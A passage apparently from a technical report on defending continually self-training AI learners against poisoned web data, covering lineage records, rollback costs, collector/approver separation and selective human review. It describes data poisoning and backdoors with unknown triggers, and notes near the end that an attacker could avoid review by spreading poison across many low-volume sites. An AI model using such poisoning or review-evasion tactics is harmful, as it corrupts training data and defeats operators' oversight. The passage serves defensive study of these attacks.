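A lineage record lists, for each item collected, the search that found it, the page that suggested the search, the examples the learner wrote from it and the first model trained on them. The operator can then find everything that depends on a bad page. Without such a record, copies can survive after the original is gone, as the malicious skills in EVOMAL did.

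To roll back, the operator restores the last model trained before the poison arrived, then repeats the later training from the archive without the affected items. If a learner updates every night and someone finds a poisoned page that entered training 20 nights ago, the operator restores the model from 21 nights ago and repeats 20 updates. Storing the old models is fairly cheap. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 90 nightly copies need about 1.4 terabytes.

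The amount of computing needed for retraining varies much more. Repeating a run of Internet Explorer would take a desktop machine 30 to 40 hours at most. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four server nodes with high-end graphics processors to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. The computing required grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so a model ten times as large, with the same amount of text per parameter, would need about 100 times as much. An operator of such a model might prefer to fine-tune it on corrections, which takes less computing but may leave some of the poison's effect in place.

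Voting methods make rollback easier. With temporal aggregation, the operator can immediately remove the models trained on data from the affected months and retrain them later. But the operator cannot start a rollback until someone notices the problem, and may never discover a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### Separating collection from approval

In many of the designs described earlier, the same component reads a page and decides whether to train on it, so a page that misleads this component gets straight into the training set. A safer design splits these jobs between a collector and an approver. The collector searches the web and submits files to the archive, but can't add anything to the training set. The approver decides which files to add, and it can't browse. It sees only the archived file, the file's provenance and the results of the other checks, and the collector can't change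 the approver's rules.

An attacker then has to mislead both components. If a false page gets past each one 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, it gets past both 9% of the time. If both run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 30%. Using different models may help, since Kong and colleagues found that rewritten product pages appealed to some models and not to others. But a fluent false claim that nothing contradicts could still convince every model, because they all read the same text.

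The closest measured result comes from Dong and colleagues, who tested a filter on search agents. The filter helped even though it used the same model as the agent, so some of the benefit seems to come from having a component that only judges the source.

Like an outlier filter, the approver needs occasional updates, and the operator should base these only on sources that people have checked.

People can't review every item, but they can review the decisions that affect many items, such as adding a site to the approved list, changing the selection rule or accepting a dataset. In PostTrainBench, where an agent may put together its training data from a few public datasets, a person could check every source in each run. For a learner that reads thousands of unrelated sites, people could realistically review only the sites that supply the most training data, and an attacker could avoid review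 by spreading the poison over many sites that each supply little.
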